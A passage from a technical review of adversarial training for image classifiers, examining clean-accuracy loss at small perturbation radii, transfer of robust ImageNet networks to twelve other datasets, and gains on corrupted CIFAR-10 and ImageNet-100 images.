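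The choice of baseline also affects the result for WRN-50-2. If its true standard accuracy is 77.23%, its average over the three smallest radii, then its loss at L2 0.25 becomes 1.02 points and its onset radius falls to 0.25. The choice barely affects the widest network, whose standard accuracy is almost the same as its average at those radii. Greater width probably increases the onset radius on ImageNet by a factor of two or three.

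Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, retested the released networks while studying whether robust networks resemble one another. The clean accuracies they measured are within 0.01 points of the original ones, which rules out most measurement errors but not the effect of chance during training. Under attack at L2 radius 0.25, the standard ResNet-50 scored 25.97% and the one trained at that radius scored 67.42%, though its accuracy on clean images was 1.66 points lower.

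Results in the same paper suggest that model size alone doesn't determine how much clean accuracy is lost. Salman and colleagues had trained VGG-16, an older convolutional design without shortcut connections, only at radius 0 and at an L2 radius of 3. Klabunde and colleagues used the same training settings to train it at radii in between. At an L2 radius of 0.25, VGG-16 lost 5.18 points of clean accuracy, more than twice as much as ResNet-18, although it has 138.4 million parameters to ResNet-18's 11.7 million.

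Some of the other new ImageNet runs appear to have failed. ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50 that splits its layers into parallel groups, scored 59.74% at L2 0.5 but 72.45% at L2 1. DenseNet-161, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones, scored 60.12% at L2 1 but 66.12% at L2 3. A larger radius is very unlikely to have raised accuracy by so much. A single bad run could shift an onset radius estimated from one of these sequences by several steps.

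### Smaller datasets with the same architectures

Klabunde and colleagues also trained four architectures on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 of the 1,000 classes.

| Architecture | Standard accuracy (%) | Cost at L2 0.25 | Cost at L2 0.5 | Cost at L2 1 | Cost at L2 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.00 | −0.28 | 1.84 | 4.70 | 9.12 |
| WRN-50-2 | 80.50 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 4.86 | 11.28 |
| DenseNet-161 | 83.30 | 0.06 | 1.14 | 2.10 | 7.04 |
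| VGG-16 | 82.52 | 2.50 | 3.90 | 8.66 | 16.06 |

The onset radius is 0.25 for VGG-16, 0.5 for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, and 1 for WRN-50-2. These values are less certain than those for the full dataset because the validation set has only 5,000 images. The standard error of an unpaired difference is about 0.8 points, and ResNet-50's gain of 0.28 points corresponds to 14 images. But VGG-16's early loss is about three standard errors and appears on both datasets, so that architecture is probably more sensitive.

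Adversarial training at an L2 radius of 0.25 did not detectably reduce ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet-100, but reduced it by 1.66 points on full ImageNet. This difference is consistent with Tsipras and colleagues' finding that adversarial training does better relative to standard training when there are fewer training images. ImageNet-100 also has fewer classes to confuse, which could also explain the difference.

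Width gave no consistent advantage on ImageNet-100. WRN-50-2 lost less than ResNet-50 at L2 0.5, about the same at 1 and more at 3.

On CIFAR-10, Klabunde and colleagues found no benefit from width. At an L2 radius of 0.5, ResNet-50 lost 11.30 points, WRN-50-2 lost 11.32 and WRN-50-4 lost 12.43. But with standard training the wide networks reached only about 83%, against 90% for ResNet-50, so the settings, which were almost the same as in the ImageNet runs, suited them badly. The clearest evidence that width helps still comes from the single set of runs on full ImageNet.

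### Transformers and ConvNeXt

Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let each patch draw information from the others, have since become common alternatives to ResNets, as has ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. No published sweep appears to train either kind on ImageNet with adversarial images alone at L∞ 2/255 or below, or at L2 0.5 or below. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) reports gains for transformers from training on clean and altered images together.

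Researchers who adversarially train these models have mostly settled on an L∞ radius of 4/255. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) compares ConvNeXt and transformer models at that radius. The four networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which include a ConvNeXt and two kinds of transformer, were also trained at 4/255. The ConvNeXt-L in that paper scored 78.8% on clean images, higher than any network in the 2020 sweep, including the standard ones. That score reflects a large model and 300 epochs of training with strong data augmentation. Measuring how much clean accuracy it lost to adversarial training would require a standard ConvNeXt-L trained in otherwise the same way.

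*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) does provide standard baselines, for three sizes of a transformer called XCiT.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Standard accuracy (%) | Accuracy after adversarial training (%) | Cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 26 | 80.36 | 72.34 | 8.02 |
| XCiT-M12 | 46 | 81.71 | 74.04 | 7.67 |
| XCiT-L12 | 104 | 82.65 | 73.76 | 8.89 |

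The smallest XCiT has about as many parameters as ResNet-50 but lost 8.02 points of clean accuracy, a third less than the 11.94 that ResNet-50 lost at L∞ 4/255. The training procedures also differed, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference. Quadrupling the size of the transformer did not reduce the drop in accuracy, but the comparison is imperfect because the largest model was trained with a two-step attack.

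These figures allow only a guess about smaller radii. In the 2020 sweep, the drop in clean accuracy at L∞ 0.5/255 was between 13% and 21% of the drop at 4/255. If the same proportions held for XCiT-S12, it would lose between 1.1 and 1.7 points at 0.5/255, still above the one-point threshold.

The training procedure can matter as much as the architecture. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) kept the radius at 4/255 and changed the training procedure. Clean accuracy rose from 62.34% to 69.10% in the transformer ViT-B, but only from 73.33% to 74.36% in another transformer, Swin-B. Both models trained for only ten epochs, so ViT-B may have gained partly because the original procedure left it undertrained.

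*ResNet strikes back* raised an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to as much as 80.4% with newer training methods and no adversarial images. That improvement is about fifteen times the largest gain in the 2020 sweep, the 0.29 points that WRN-50-2 gained at L2 0.03. Even if that smaller gain is real, it could disappear when the standard network is trained with the newer methods.

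## Reusing the ImageNet models on twelve other datasets

Salman and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks for transfer learning, which means reusing a trained network on a new task. Adversarial training made transfer much better on several datasets, even though it lowers ImageNet accuracy at the usual radii. This was unexpected because Kornblith, Shlens and Le had already found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to transfer better.

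### Two ways to reuse a network

The last layer of an ImageNet classifier turns the outputs of the layer before it, called features, into scores for 1,000 classes. In fixed-feature transfer, Salman and colleagues replaced that layer with a new one for the new dataset's classes, froze all the other weights, and trained the new layer for 150 epochs. In full-network transfer, they used the same settings but froze none of the weights.

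Fixed-feature transfer evaluates the features learned on ImageNet without changing them. Full-network transfer can improve poor features, so the choice of starting network should matter less.

For each dataset, they used one set of random seeds to choose the best architecture, radius and learning rate. They then repeated the transfer ten times with new seeds and averaged the results. The table gives these averages as percentages.

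| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Fixed-feature, standard | Fixed-feature, adversarial | Full-network, standard | Full-network, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 100 aircraft types | 6,667 | 38.52 | 44.24 | 86.19 | 86.26 |
| Birdsnap | 500 bird species | 32,677 | 48.40 | 50.75 | 75.90 | 76.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 objects and animals | 50,000 | 81.29 | 95.50 | 97.72 | 98.70 |
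| CIFAR-100 | 100 varied classes | 50,000 | 60.08 | 81.16 | 86.20 | 89.22 |
| Caltech-101 | 101 varied classes | 3,030 | 90.01 | 92.54 | 94.85 | 95.67 |
| Caltech-256 | 257 varied classes | 15,420 | 82.87 | 85.16 | 86.54 | 87.92 |
| Cars | 196 car models | 8,144 | 44.54 | 51.35 | 91.37 | 91.37 |
| DTD | 47 textures | 3,760 | 70.32 | 70.38 | 76.11 | 77.05 |
| Flowers | 102 flower species | 2,040 | 91.83 | 92.05 | 97.13 | 96.94 |
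| Food | 101 dishes | 75,750 | 65.73 | 69.32 | 88.61 | 89.10 |
| Pets | 37 cat and dog breeds | 3,680 | 91.92 | 92.08 | 94.43 | 94.36 |
| SUN397 | 397 kinds of scene | 19,850 | 56.02 | 58.80 | 63.90 | 64.97 |

With fixed features, the best adversarially trained network beat the best standard one by 21.08 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.78 points on SUN397. After full-network transfer, those gains shrank to 3.02 and 1.07 points. On Aircraft, Cars, Flowers and Pets, the two kinds of network differed by no more than 0.2 points.

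The ten repeats varied only the training on the new dataset. If a network learned unusually good or bad features on ImageNet, all ten repeats would use them, and the error bars would not reflect the difference. The search also favoured adversarial training because it included nine adversarially trained candidates for every standard one.

Salman and colleagues also used ResNet-50 networks as the starting point for systems that locate objects in photographs. These systems are usually scored by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. Microsoft's *Adversarial robustness as a prior for better transfer learning*, the team's own summary, reports a rise from 52.80 to 53.87 on the VOC dataset and from 39.61 to 40.13 on the larger COCO dataset. When the system also had to trace each object's outline, its score for the outlines rose from 36.98 to 37.23. A conference reviewer of Salman and colleagues'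 paper pointed out that COCO scores typically vary by up to about 0.3 between runs. Averaging over four runs makes the COCO figures more reliable, but the outline gain of 0.25 is still small enough to doubt.

### The best radius depends on the dataset

The table shows how strongly the effect of the radius varies for a single architecture, ResNet-50. It gives fixed-feature accuracy as a percentage. For the last two columns, Salman and colleagues shrank every image to 32×32 pixels and then enlarged it again.

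| Dataset | Standard | L2 0.05 | L2 0.5 | L2 3 | Shrunk images, standard | Shrunk images, L2 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 37.27 | 39.71 | 41.64 | 39.32 | 15.87 | 28.59 |
| Birdsnap | 48.35 | 48.24 | 47.48 | 37.10 | 13.85 | 22.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61 | 83.78 | 91.10 | 94.77 | 79.63 | 94.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.94 | 63.13 | 74.18 | 79.43 | 58.01 | 79.50 |
| Caltech-101 | 88.95 | 90.26 | 91.04 | 87.43 | 56.55 | 78.86 |
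| Caltech-256 | 82.21 | 82.51 | 81.21 | 75.42 | 42.73 | 59.79 |
| Cars | 44.52 | 46.74 | 47.28 | 40.34 | 13.16 | 24.19 |
| DTD | 68.14 | 68.16 | 65.21 | 59.59 | 41.28 | 43.83 |
| Flowers | 91.28 | 91.12 | 90.52 | 86.49 | 66.65 | 78.31 |
| Food | 65.49 | 65.95 | 64.23 | 58.90 | 36.46 | 46.45 |
| Pets | 90.92 | 91.16 | 89.57 | 82.54 | 53.98 | 69.43 |
| SUN397 | 54.69 | 54.15 | 53.43 | 49.30 | 23.62 | 33.90 |

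On CIFAR-10, accuracy rises from 79.61% to 94.77% as the radius increases to L2 3, even though the same change lowers ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by about 13 points. On Food, accuracy is roughly flat up to L2 0.05, apart from a dip to 63.59% at 0.03, and then falls to 58.90% at L2 3. At that radius, accuracy is lower than with the standard network on nine of the twelve datasets, all but the two CIFAR datasets and Aircraft.

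Salman and colleagues found a similar split when they fine-tuned six more architectures, including DenseNet-161 and VGG-16, at an L2 radius of 3. Compared with standard training, accuracy rose for all six on CIFAR-10 and fell for all six on Caltech-256, Cars and Pets. DenseNet-161's accuracy rose from 97.84% to 98.67% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 94.55% to 91.85% on Pets.

They think that robustness and ImageNet accuracy affect transfer separately, so adversarial training would improve the features by making them robust but worsen them by lowering ImageNet accuracy. To test this, they held the L2 radius at 3 and found that architectures with higher ImageNet accuracy still transferred better. On CIFAR-10, ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variation among the six adversarially trained networks, compared with 79% among the six standard ones. But the relationship was weaker for the adversarially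 trained networks on four of the seven datasets compared, and six networks are too few to estimate it well. If the idea is right, very small radii should be attractive for transfer, provided that they improve the features at all, because they barely reduce ImageNet accuracy.

### Fineness of detail

Salman and colleagues suggest that the best radius is 3 for CIFAR-10 but near zero for Food because datasets whose classes differ in finer details need a smaller radius. Their example is a dataset of images that are black except for one pixel, which has value 0 in the first class and δ in the second. A standard network's features should separate the two classes however small δ is. A network trained at L2 radius ε is trained to be insensitive to changes of length up to ε, so its features may not distinguish the classes when δ is smaller than ε.

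Enlarging a small image makes its details coarser in this sense. The transfer code enlarges CIFAR-10 test images from 32 pixels wide to 256 before cropping them. Each original pixel then covers about 64 pixels, so the L2 distance between two images grows roughly eightfold. Ignoring changes of length 3 in the enlarged image is like ignoring changes of about 0.4 in the original, which is less than the radius of 0.5 that researchers commonly use on CIFAR-10 itself.

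One experiment tests this explanation by shrinking the images in every dataset to the resolution of CIFAR-10. The ResNet-50 trained at an L2 radius of 3 then did better than the standard network on all twelve datasets. It went from 8.38 points below the standard network to 15.45 above it on Pets, and from 6.59 below to 9.99 above on Food. Resolution therefore has a large influence on which radius works best.

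It is less clear that fineness of detail is the reason. Shrinking and enlarging an image also blurs it, and blur may reduce the standard network's accuracy more. On Food, shrinking the images lowered the standard network's accuracy by 29.03 points and the adversarially trained network's by 12.45. The adversarially trained network was more accurate on the shrunken images because it lost less, and its accuracy was still well below what either network achieved on sharp images.

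The best radii at full resolution also fit the explanation poorly. Aircraft and Cars have classes that differ in small parts, yet ResNet-50 did best on them at L2 radii of 1 and 0.5. SUN397's classes are whole scenes, which differ more, but its best radius was 0.01, where the gain over standard training was only 0.13 points. These results do not refute the idea, because distance in pixel space is different from similarity to a human observer, but they make it hard to predict the best radius for a new dataset from its classes. The reviewer who questioned the COCO gains called resolution a crude proxy, and Salman and colleagues say further work is needed.

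### A ten-point jump at the smallest radius

The most striking result at a very small radius comes from WRN-50-4, the widest network. Increasing the L2 training radius from 0 to 0.01 raised its fixed-feature accuracy from 79.81% to 89.90% on CIFAR-10 and from 55.92% to 58.75% on SUN397. Its ImageNet accuracy changed by only 0.11 percentage points.

WRN-50-4 gained an average of 4.7 points across the twelve datasets from this first step and ResNet-50 gained 0.8, while ResNet-18 lost 0.3 and WRN-50-2 lost 1.0. The pattern was the same but smaller for full-network transfer, where WRN-50-4 gained an average of 0.8 points and no other network gained more than 0.1.

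WRN-50-4 also accounts for much of the headline result. In Microsoft's summary of fixed-feature transfer, it has the best adversarial figure on all twelve datasets but the best standard figure on only two. The last column of the table uses only the other three networks and gives their best adversarial accuracy minus their best standard accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset | WRN-50-4, standard (%) | WRN-50-4, L2 0.01 (%) | Gain, all four networks | Gain without WRN-50-4 |
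|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 35.74 | 43.76 | 5.45 | 3.14 |
| Birdsnap | 45.45 | 50.72 | 2.37 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.81 | 89.90 | 14.22 | 13.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.68 | 72.88 | 20.94 | 20.47 |
| Caltech-101 | 89.34 | 92.20 | 2.64 | 1.68 |
| Caltech-256 | 82.68 | 85.07 | 2.30 | 0.56 |
| Cars | 43.01 | 45.86 | 6.04 | 2.65 |
| DTD | 67.85 | 69.95 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Flowers | 90.67 | 91.84 | −0.06 | −0.64 |
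| Food | 65.04 | 69.26 | 3.46 | 0.15 |
| Pets | 91.83 | 91.82 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| SUN397 | 55.92 | 58.75 | 2.83 | −0.75 |

Without WRN-50-4, the gains on CIFAR hardly change, those on Aircraft and Cars fall by about half, and the gain on Birdsnap falls by about two thirds. The gain on Food almost disappears, and SUN397 goes from a gain of 2.83 points to a loss of 0.75. Even this comparison favours adversarial training, because it compares the best of 27 adversarially trained networks with the best of only three standard ones.

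The jump is too large and too widespread to be sampling error. A lucky ImageNet run at radius 0.01 is also unlikely to explain it, because the WRN-50-4 networks trained at 0.03 and 0.05 give similar results. The three networks scored 89.90%, 90.35% and 90.48% on CIFAR-10, and were within about a point of one another on most of the other datasets.

On CIFAR-10, the first 0.01 of radius added ten points of accuracy, but the next 0.04 added only 0.58. That is odd if the perturbations themselves caused the jump, because the loss is nearly linear so close to an image and we would expect the benefit to keep growing. Accuracy in ResNet-18 and WRN-50-2 did grow between 0.01 and 0.05, by 5.34 and 2.25 points, after falling slightly at 0.01.

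A difference in training could produce such a pattern, though nobody has confirmed one. For example, the standard WRN-50-4 might have been trained with a different number of epochs, weight decay or image preprocessing from the adversarially trained versions. The paper and its supplement document no such difference and state that Salman and colleagues used the same procedure for all their models. However, the paper is not entirely consistent about this architecture, since the text mentions a coarser set of radii but the tables cover the same nine L2 radii as for the other networks.

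The standard WRN-50-4 has higher ImageNet accuracy than the standard WRN-50-2, but it transferred worse on ten of the twelve datasets, and by 1.2 points on average over all twelve. This drop could account for about a quarter of the average jump. The rest comes from the adversarially trained WRN-50-4 networks doing better than standard networks of any width.

Two checks would narrow this down. The one that takes less compute is to refit the last layer on the released networks, since Madry Lab has published the WRN-50-4 trained at 0.01. This would reveal a problem in the transfer stage, such as a badly chosen learning rate. At least one result is a sign of such a problem, as WRN-50-4 scores 38.77% on Cars at L2 0.5, about ten points below its results at the neighbouring radii.

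The more informative control is to train WRN-50-4 with the adversarial-training code at a radius of exactly 0, alongside new standard networks and new networks at 0.01, with several ImageNet seeds for each. If the radius-0 networks transferred as well as the ones trained at 0.01, something in the training procedure other than the perturbations would explain the jump. If only the networks at 0.01 transferred well, the perturbations would explain it.

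The answer also affects Salman and colleagues' conclusion that transfer keeps improving with width in adversarially trained networks but levels off or gets worse in standard ones. Doubling the width of the standard ResNet-50 improved fixed-feature accuracy on eleven of the twelve datasets. Only the step to WRN-50-4 made standard networks worse, so the contrast depends on the same doubtful comparison. The paper's reviewer objected more generally that four networks are too few to establish a trend and that the wider ones are also more complex.

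### Small radii in the other three networks

The other three networks give better evidence about whether a very small radius helps transfer. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, all three did better with fixed features after adversarial training at L2 radii of 0.03 and 0.05 than after standard training, by 1.9 to 5.2 points. For ResNet-50, a radius of 0.05 gave about a quarter of the improvement from a radius of 3 and lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.21 points.

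These gains are more believable than the jump in WRN-50-4 because they appear in three architectures and continue to grow at larger radii. They are still uncertain, because fixed-feature results can move by more than two points without any change of radius. Salman and colleagues list the standard ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-100 as 57.94% in the table of L2 results and 55.57% in the table of L∞ results. The difference may come from a new fit of the last layer or a second pretrained network. At an L2 radius of 0.01, ResNet-50 gained 2.51 points on CIFAR-10, while the other two networks lost 1.58 and 0.33.

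On the other ten datasets, a radius of 0.05 made almost no difference overall. ResNet-50 gained 0.6 points on average, ResNet-18 gained 0.1 and WRN-50-2 lost 0.7. Full-network transfer at this radius raised CIFAR-100 accuracy by 0.4 to 0.7 points in all three networks. The evidence for a benefit at very small radii therefore comes mostly from small images that were enlarged.

L∞ training gave even larger CIFAR gains at its smallest radius. At 0.5/255, ResNet-50's fixed-feature accuracy rose from 78.16% to 90.55% on CIFAR-10 and from 55.57% to 72.89% on CIFAR-100. For both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, the CIFAR accuracies at this radius fall between those at L2 0.25 and L2 0.5, and so do the drops in ImageNet accuracy. The two norms appear to improve transfer by about the same amount for a given drop in ImageNet accuracy.

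### Transfer from few examples

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) studied the same question in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, with particular attention to small training sets. They used four ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet, one with standard training and three with adversarial training at radii of L2 3, L∞ 4/255 and L∞ 8/255. The new tasks were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers) and three sets of small greyscale images: MNIST, Fashion MNIST (clothing) and KMNIST (Japanese characters).

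They used a procedure between fixed-feature and full-network transfer, training a new last layer together with zero, one, three or nine of the network's blocks and freezing the rest. Each block contains three convolutional layers. They used random subsets of 100 to 25,600 training images. Training one or three blocks worked best.

With three blocks, the network trained at an L2 radius of 3 beat the standard one on all six datasets, and its lead was usually largest when there were few training images. On CIFAR-10 with 3,200 images, the lead was about five points. It also learned faster and was already ahead on all six after 11 epochs. This suggests that its features needed less adjustment for the new task. If so, it would need fewer examples, and its lead would shrink as more data let the standard network catch up.

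These results support those of Salman and colleagues at large radii, but the datasets were favourable. All six have images much smaller than ImageNet's, and Utrera and colleagues enlarged them before transfer. Under the same condition, the shrunk-image experiment found a benefit on every dataset. The study also gives no direct evidence about very small radii, because its smallest L∞ radius, 4/255, was eight times the smallest that Salman and colleagues tried. Its 14,400 fine-tuned networks all come from four pretrained ones. The repeated runs show that the result does not depend on which examples the network learns from, but retraining those four on ImageNet could still change the size of the gap.

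One experiment replaced the adversarial changes with random noise, with the same L2 limit of 3. The network trained on noise transferred better than the standard one but clearly worse than the adversarially trained ones. Training with a single-step attack worked almost as well as training with twenty steps. Part of the benefit may therefore come from training on altered images of any kind, with a further gain when the alterations raise the loss.

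Utrera and colleagues think that adversarial training makes a network rely more on shapes and less on textures. They tested this on Stylized ImageNet, whose images keep their shapes but have the textures of paintings. After fine-tuning on it, the network trained at an L2 radius of 3 scored 64.2% and the standard one 36.1%. On Caltech-101 images reduced to 32×32 pixels, which removes most fine texture, the scores were 83.7% and 79.1%. But relying less on texture probably doesn't fully explain why adversarially trained networks transfer well, because networks that Salman and colleagues trained directly on Stylized ImageNet transferred less well than adversarially trained ones on every dataset they compared.

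An earlier study by Shafahi and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. According to Utrera and colleagues, that study's network, trained on ImageNet at an L∞ radius of 5 (presumably in grey levels), transferred less accurately than a standard one. They respond that their own network, trained at an L2 radius of 3, transferred better. The choice of norm is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the ResNet-50 networks that Salman and colleagues trained at L∞ radii of 4/255 and 8/255 also beat the standard one on both datasets, with either transfer procedure. Differences in ImageNet training or the transfer procedure are more plausible causes.

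## Small-radius training tested on corrupted images

A small training radius can help far more on corrupted images than on clean ones. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained networks at many radii and chose the radius that gave the best accuracy on noisy, blurred and otherwise corrupted images. Most earlier studies had concluded that adversarial training does not help with such corruptions, but according to Kireev and colleagues, those studies used existing robust models without adjusting the radius.

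The test sets, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, contain ordinary test images altered by 15 artificial corruptions at five levels of severity. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather effects such as fog, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Corruption accuracy is the average accuracy over all corruptions and severities. The networks were 18-layer ResNets, trained on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet-100 made from every tenth ImageNet class. The table shows the best radius for each norm.

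| Dataset and training | Radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0 | 95.1 | 74.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 1/255 | 93.3 | 82.7 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.1 | 93.6 | 83.4 |
| ImageNet-100, standard | 0 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| ImageNet-100, L∞ | 0.05/255 | 86.5 | 47.7 |
| ImageNet-100, L2 | 0.05 | 86.3 | 48.4 |

On CIFAR-10, training at L∞ 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points and raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8.1 points. At the usual radius of 8/255, accuracy on corrupted images was 73.8%, slightly below the standard network's. The gain at the small radius is much too large to be chance, since three runs of a related method, which also perturbs the network's inner layers, had a standard deviation of 0.2 points. L2 training raised a larger network's accuracy on corrupted images from 75.6% to 85.5%, an even bigger gain.

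The loss of clean accuracy is also statistically significant, at more than five standard errors. Tsipras and colleagues had tried no L∞ radius below 2/255, so this result shows that the loss on CIFAR-10 begins at 1/255 or less. In L2, clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points at a radius of 0.1, so the loss begins at no more than about a third of the earlier value of 0.31. At the L∞ radius of 1/255, which is one grey level, clean accuracy fell by 1.8 points, compared with 1.28 points per grey level in the earlier network at 2/255. The networks differ, but these results show no sign of a harmless range that extends up to 1/255.

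Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the alternatives. AugMix, which trains on blends of randomly altered copies of each image, reached 86.6% accuracy on corrupted images and 95.0% on clean ones, although some of its alterations resemble the test corruptions. Adding L2 adversarial training to AugMix raised corruption accuracy to 88.3%. AdvProp, a form of mixed training, scored 94.7% on clean images and 82.9% on corrupted ones. *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes adversarial training with a tuned radius as competitive on common corruptions, which seems fair for CIFAR-10.

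### Little gain on ImageNet-100

The best L∞ radius on ImageNet-100 was a twentieth of a grey level, which is a tenth of the smallest L∞ radius that Salman and colleagues tried on full ImageNet. Changes within this radius have an L2 length of at most 0.08. Clean accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points, or about five of the 5,000 validation images.

Small-radius L∞ training raised average accuracy on corrupted images by only 0.2 points, because losses on milder corruption offset most of the gains on severe corruption. Compared with the standard network, the L∞ network was 0.8 points less accurate at the second and third severity levels and 2.0 points more accurate at the highest. The L2 network lost 0.8 points at the lowest severity and gained 2.5 at the highest.

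Kireev and colleagues chose each radius using the same 15 corruptions on which they report accuracy. A gain of 0.2 points could easily come from picking the best of eight L∞ radii. As a check, they chose the radii again using four other corruptions. Only the L∞ radius on ImageNet-100 changed, and the network trained at the new radius also scored 47.7%, so 0.05/255 is not a sharp optimum. The large CIFAR-10 gain clearly doesn't depend on how they chose the radius.

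Adversarial training also changed the networks' expected calibration error, which is the average gap between their confidence and their accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the error fell from 16.6% to 10.8% with L∞ training and to 10.5% with L2 training. On corrupted ImageNet-100 images, it fell from 10.0% to 9.4% with L2 training but rose to 12.4% with L∞ training.

### Which corruptions improve

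The table shows where the gain on CIFAR-10 comes from. It gives percentage accuracy at each L2 radius for seven of the corruptions and the average over all fifteen.

| Corruption | Standard | L2 0.01 | L2 0.05 | L2 0.1 | L2 0.2 | L2 0.5 | L2 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 77.2 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
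| JPEG compression | 79.3 | 86.0 | 89.9 | 90.2 | 89.9 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| Frost | 80.6 | 84.4 | 87.5 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.2 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 90.2 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 71.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 63.5 | 59.3 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

Adversarial training with a radius of only 0.01, about a twentieth of a grey level per pixel value when spread evenly, raised average accuracy by 3.6 points. With a radius of 0.1, the model was more accurate than one trained normally for twelve of the fifteen corruptions, but less accurate for brightness, fog and contrast.

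The losses on fog and contrast are large and begin at the smallest radius. This may be because fog and low contrast shrink the differences between pixel values. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small differences, which in a low-contrast image may include those that separate two classes.

Kireev and colleagues list clean accuracy only at the best radius, but accuracy on brightened images is a rough guide to clean accuracy at other radii because brightening is the least damaging corruption. At L2 0.1, accuracy on brightened images fell by 1.3 points, close to the clean loss of 1.5. At 0.05 it fell by only 0.3 points, while average corruption accuracy rose by 7.3 points, compared with 8.8 at 0.1. A radius of 0.05 may therefore give most of the benefit with a much smaller loss of clean accuracy.

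The benefit of such small radii is surprising because the corruptions change images far more. The most severe Gaussian noise has an average L2 length of 5.3, more than fifty times the best training radius. A linear model with weight vector w shows how this is possible. The worst-case change of length ε shifts the model's output by ε‖w‖₂. A random change of length r, spread over n values, typically shifts it by only r‖w‖₂/√n, because most of the change is in directions that do not affect the output. For a CIFAR-10 image, √n is about 55, so a worst-case change of length 0.1 has about the same effect as random noise of length 5.5. Real networks are not linear and blur is not random, so this is only a rough guide. Kireev and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism, in which moving the nearest decision boundary further away also increases the average distance to the boundary.

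### Why one attack step is enough

At the small radii, Kireev and colleagues altered each image with a single gradient step, using FGSM for L∞ and a step of length ε along the gradient for L2. This takes roughly twice as much computation as standard training.

A single step suffices because, as Mądry and colleagues observed, the loss is often nearly linear close to an image:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ∇ₓL(θ, x, y) · δ

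The error in this approximation grows roughly with the square of the radius, so it matters much less at 1/255 than at 8/255. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) states that one-step training can lead to catastrophic overfitting when the loss is not close to linear.

In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter describe the failure as a sudden drop to 0% in accuracy against PGD on the training images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), saw such a collapse at around the 23rd epoch of one FGSM run, together with a sharp fall in local linearity. To avoid it, Kireev and colleagues used ten steps of PGD at 8/255. They trained their L2 0.1 network with one step, then attacked it with 100 steps and five restarts. It was much more robust than the standard network, so the one-step training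 had not failed in this way.

### Random noise and gradient penalties

Kireev and colleagues trained on images with added Gaussian noise to test whether any small alteration of the training images would help as much as an attack. They also tried penalising the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which in theory has the same effect as adversarial training when the radius is small enough. They tuned the strength of each method for corruption accuracy. The last two columns of the table show their average results for the three noise corruptions and for the other twelve.

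| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean (%) | All 15 corruptions (%) | Three noise corruptions (%) | Other 12 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1 | 74.6 | 52.9 | 80.1 |
| Gradient penalty | 93.4 | 78.3 | 69.6 | 80.5 |
| Noise on every image | 92.5 | 80.5 | 84.6 | 79.4 |
| Noise on half the images | 93.2 | 85.0 | 89.8 | 83.9 |
| Adversarial, L2 0.1 | 93.6 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 83.8 |

Adding noise to every training image raised accuracy on noisy images but slightly lowered it on the other corruptions, apparently because the network adapted to one amount of noise. In n dimensions, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ almost always has a length close to σ√n, which is 2.8 for the σ of 0.05 used here. Training therefore lowers the average loss at that distance from each image but does little to constrain the loss closer in. On 1,000 test images, the network's loss was lowest at nearly the training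 noise level and higher on clean images. Adversarial training did not have this problem because it searches for the worst change anywhere within the radius.

On CIFAR-10, adding noise to only half the training images largely solved the problem. The network trained this way did better overall than the adversarially trained one, but only because it had trained on the kind of noise in the test. The two were equal on the other twelve corruptions. On ImageNet-100, adding noise to half the images raised corruption accuracy to 55.2%, compared with 48.4% for L2 adversarial training, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points.

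*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses "adversarial" for training on blurred or noisy images. Its transformers improved on the kind of corruption they had trained on but not on other kinds, and their accuracy on clean ImageNet images barely changed.

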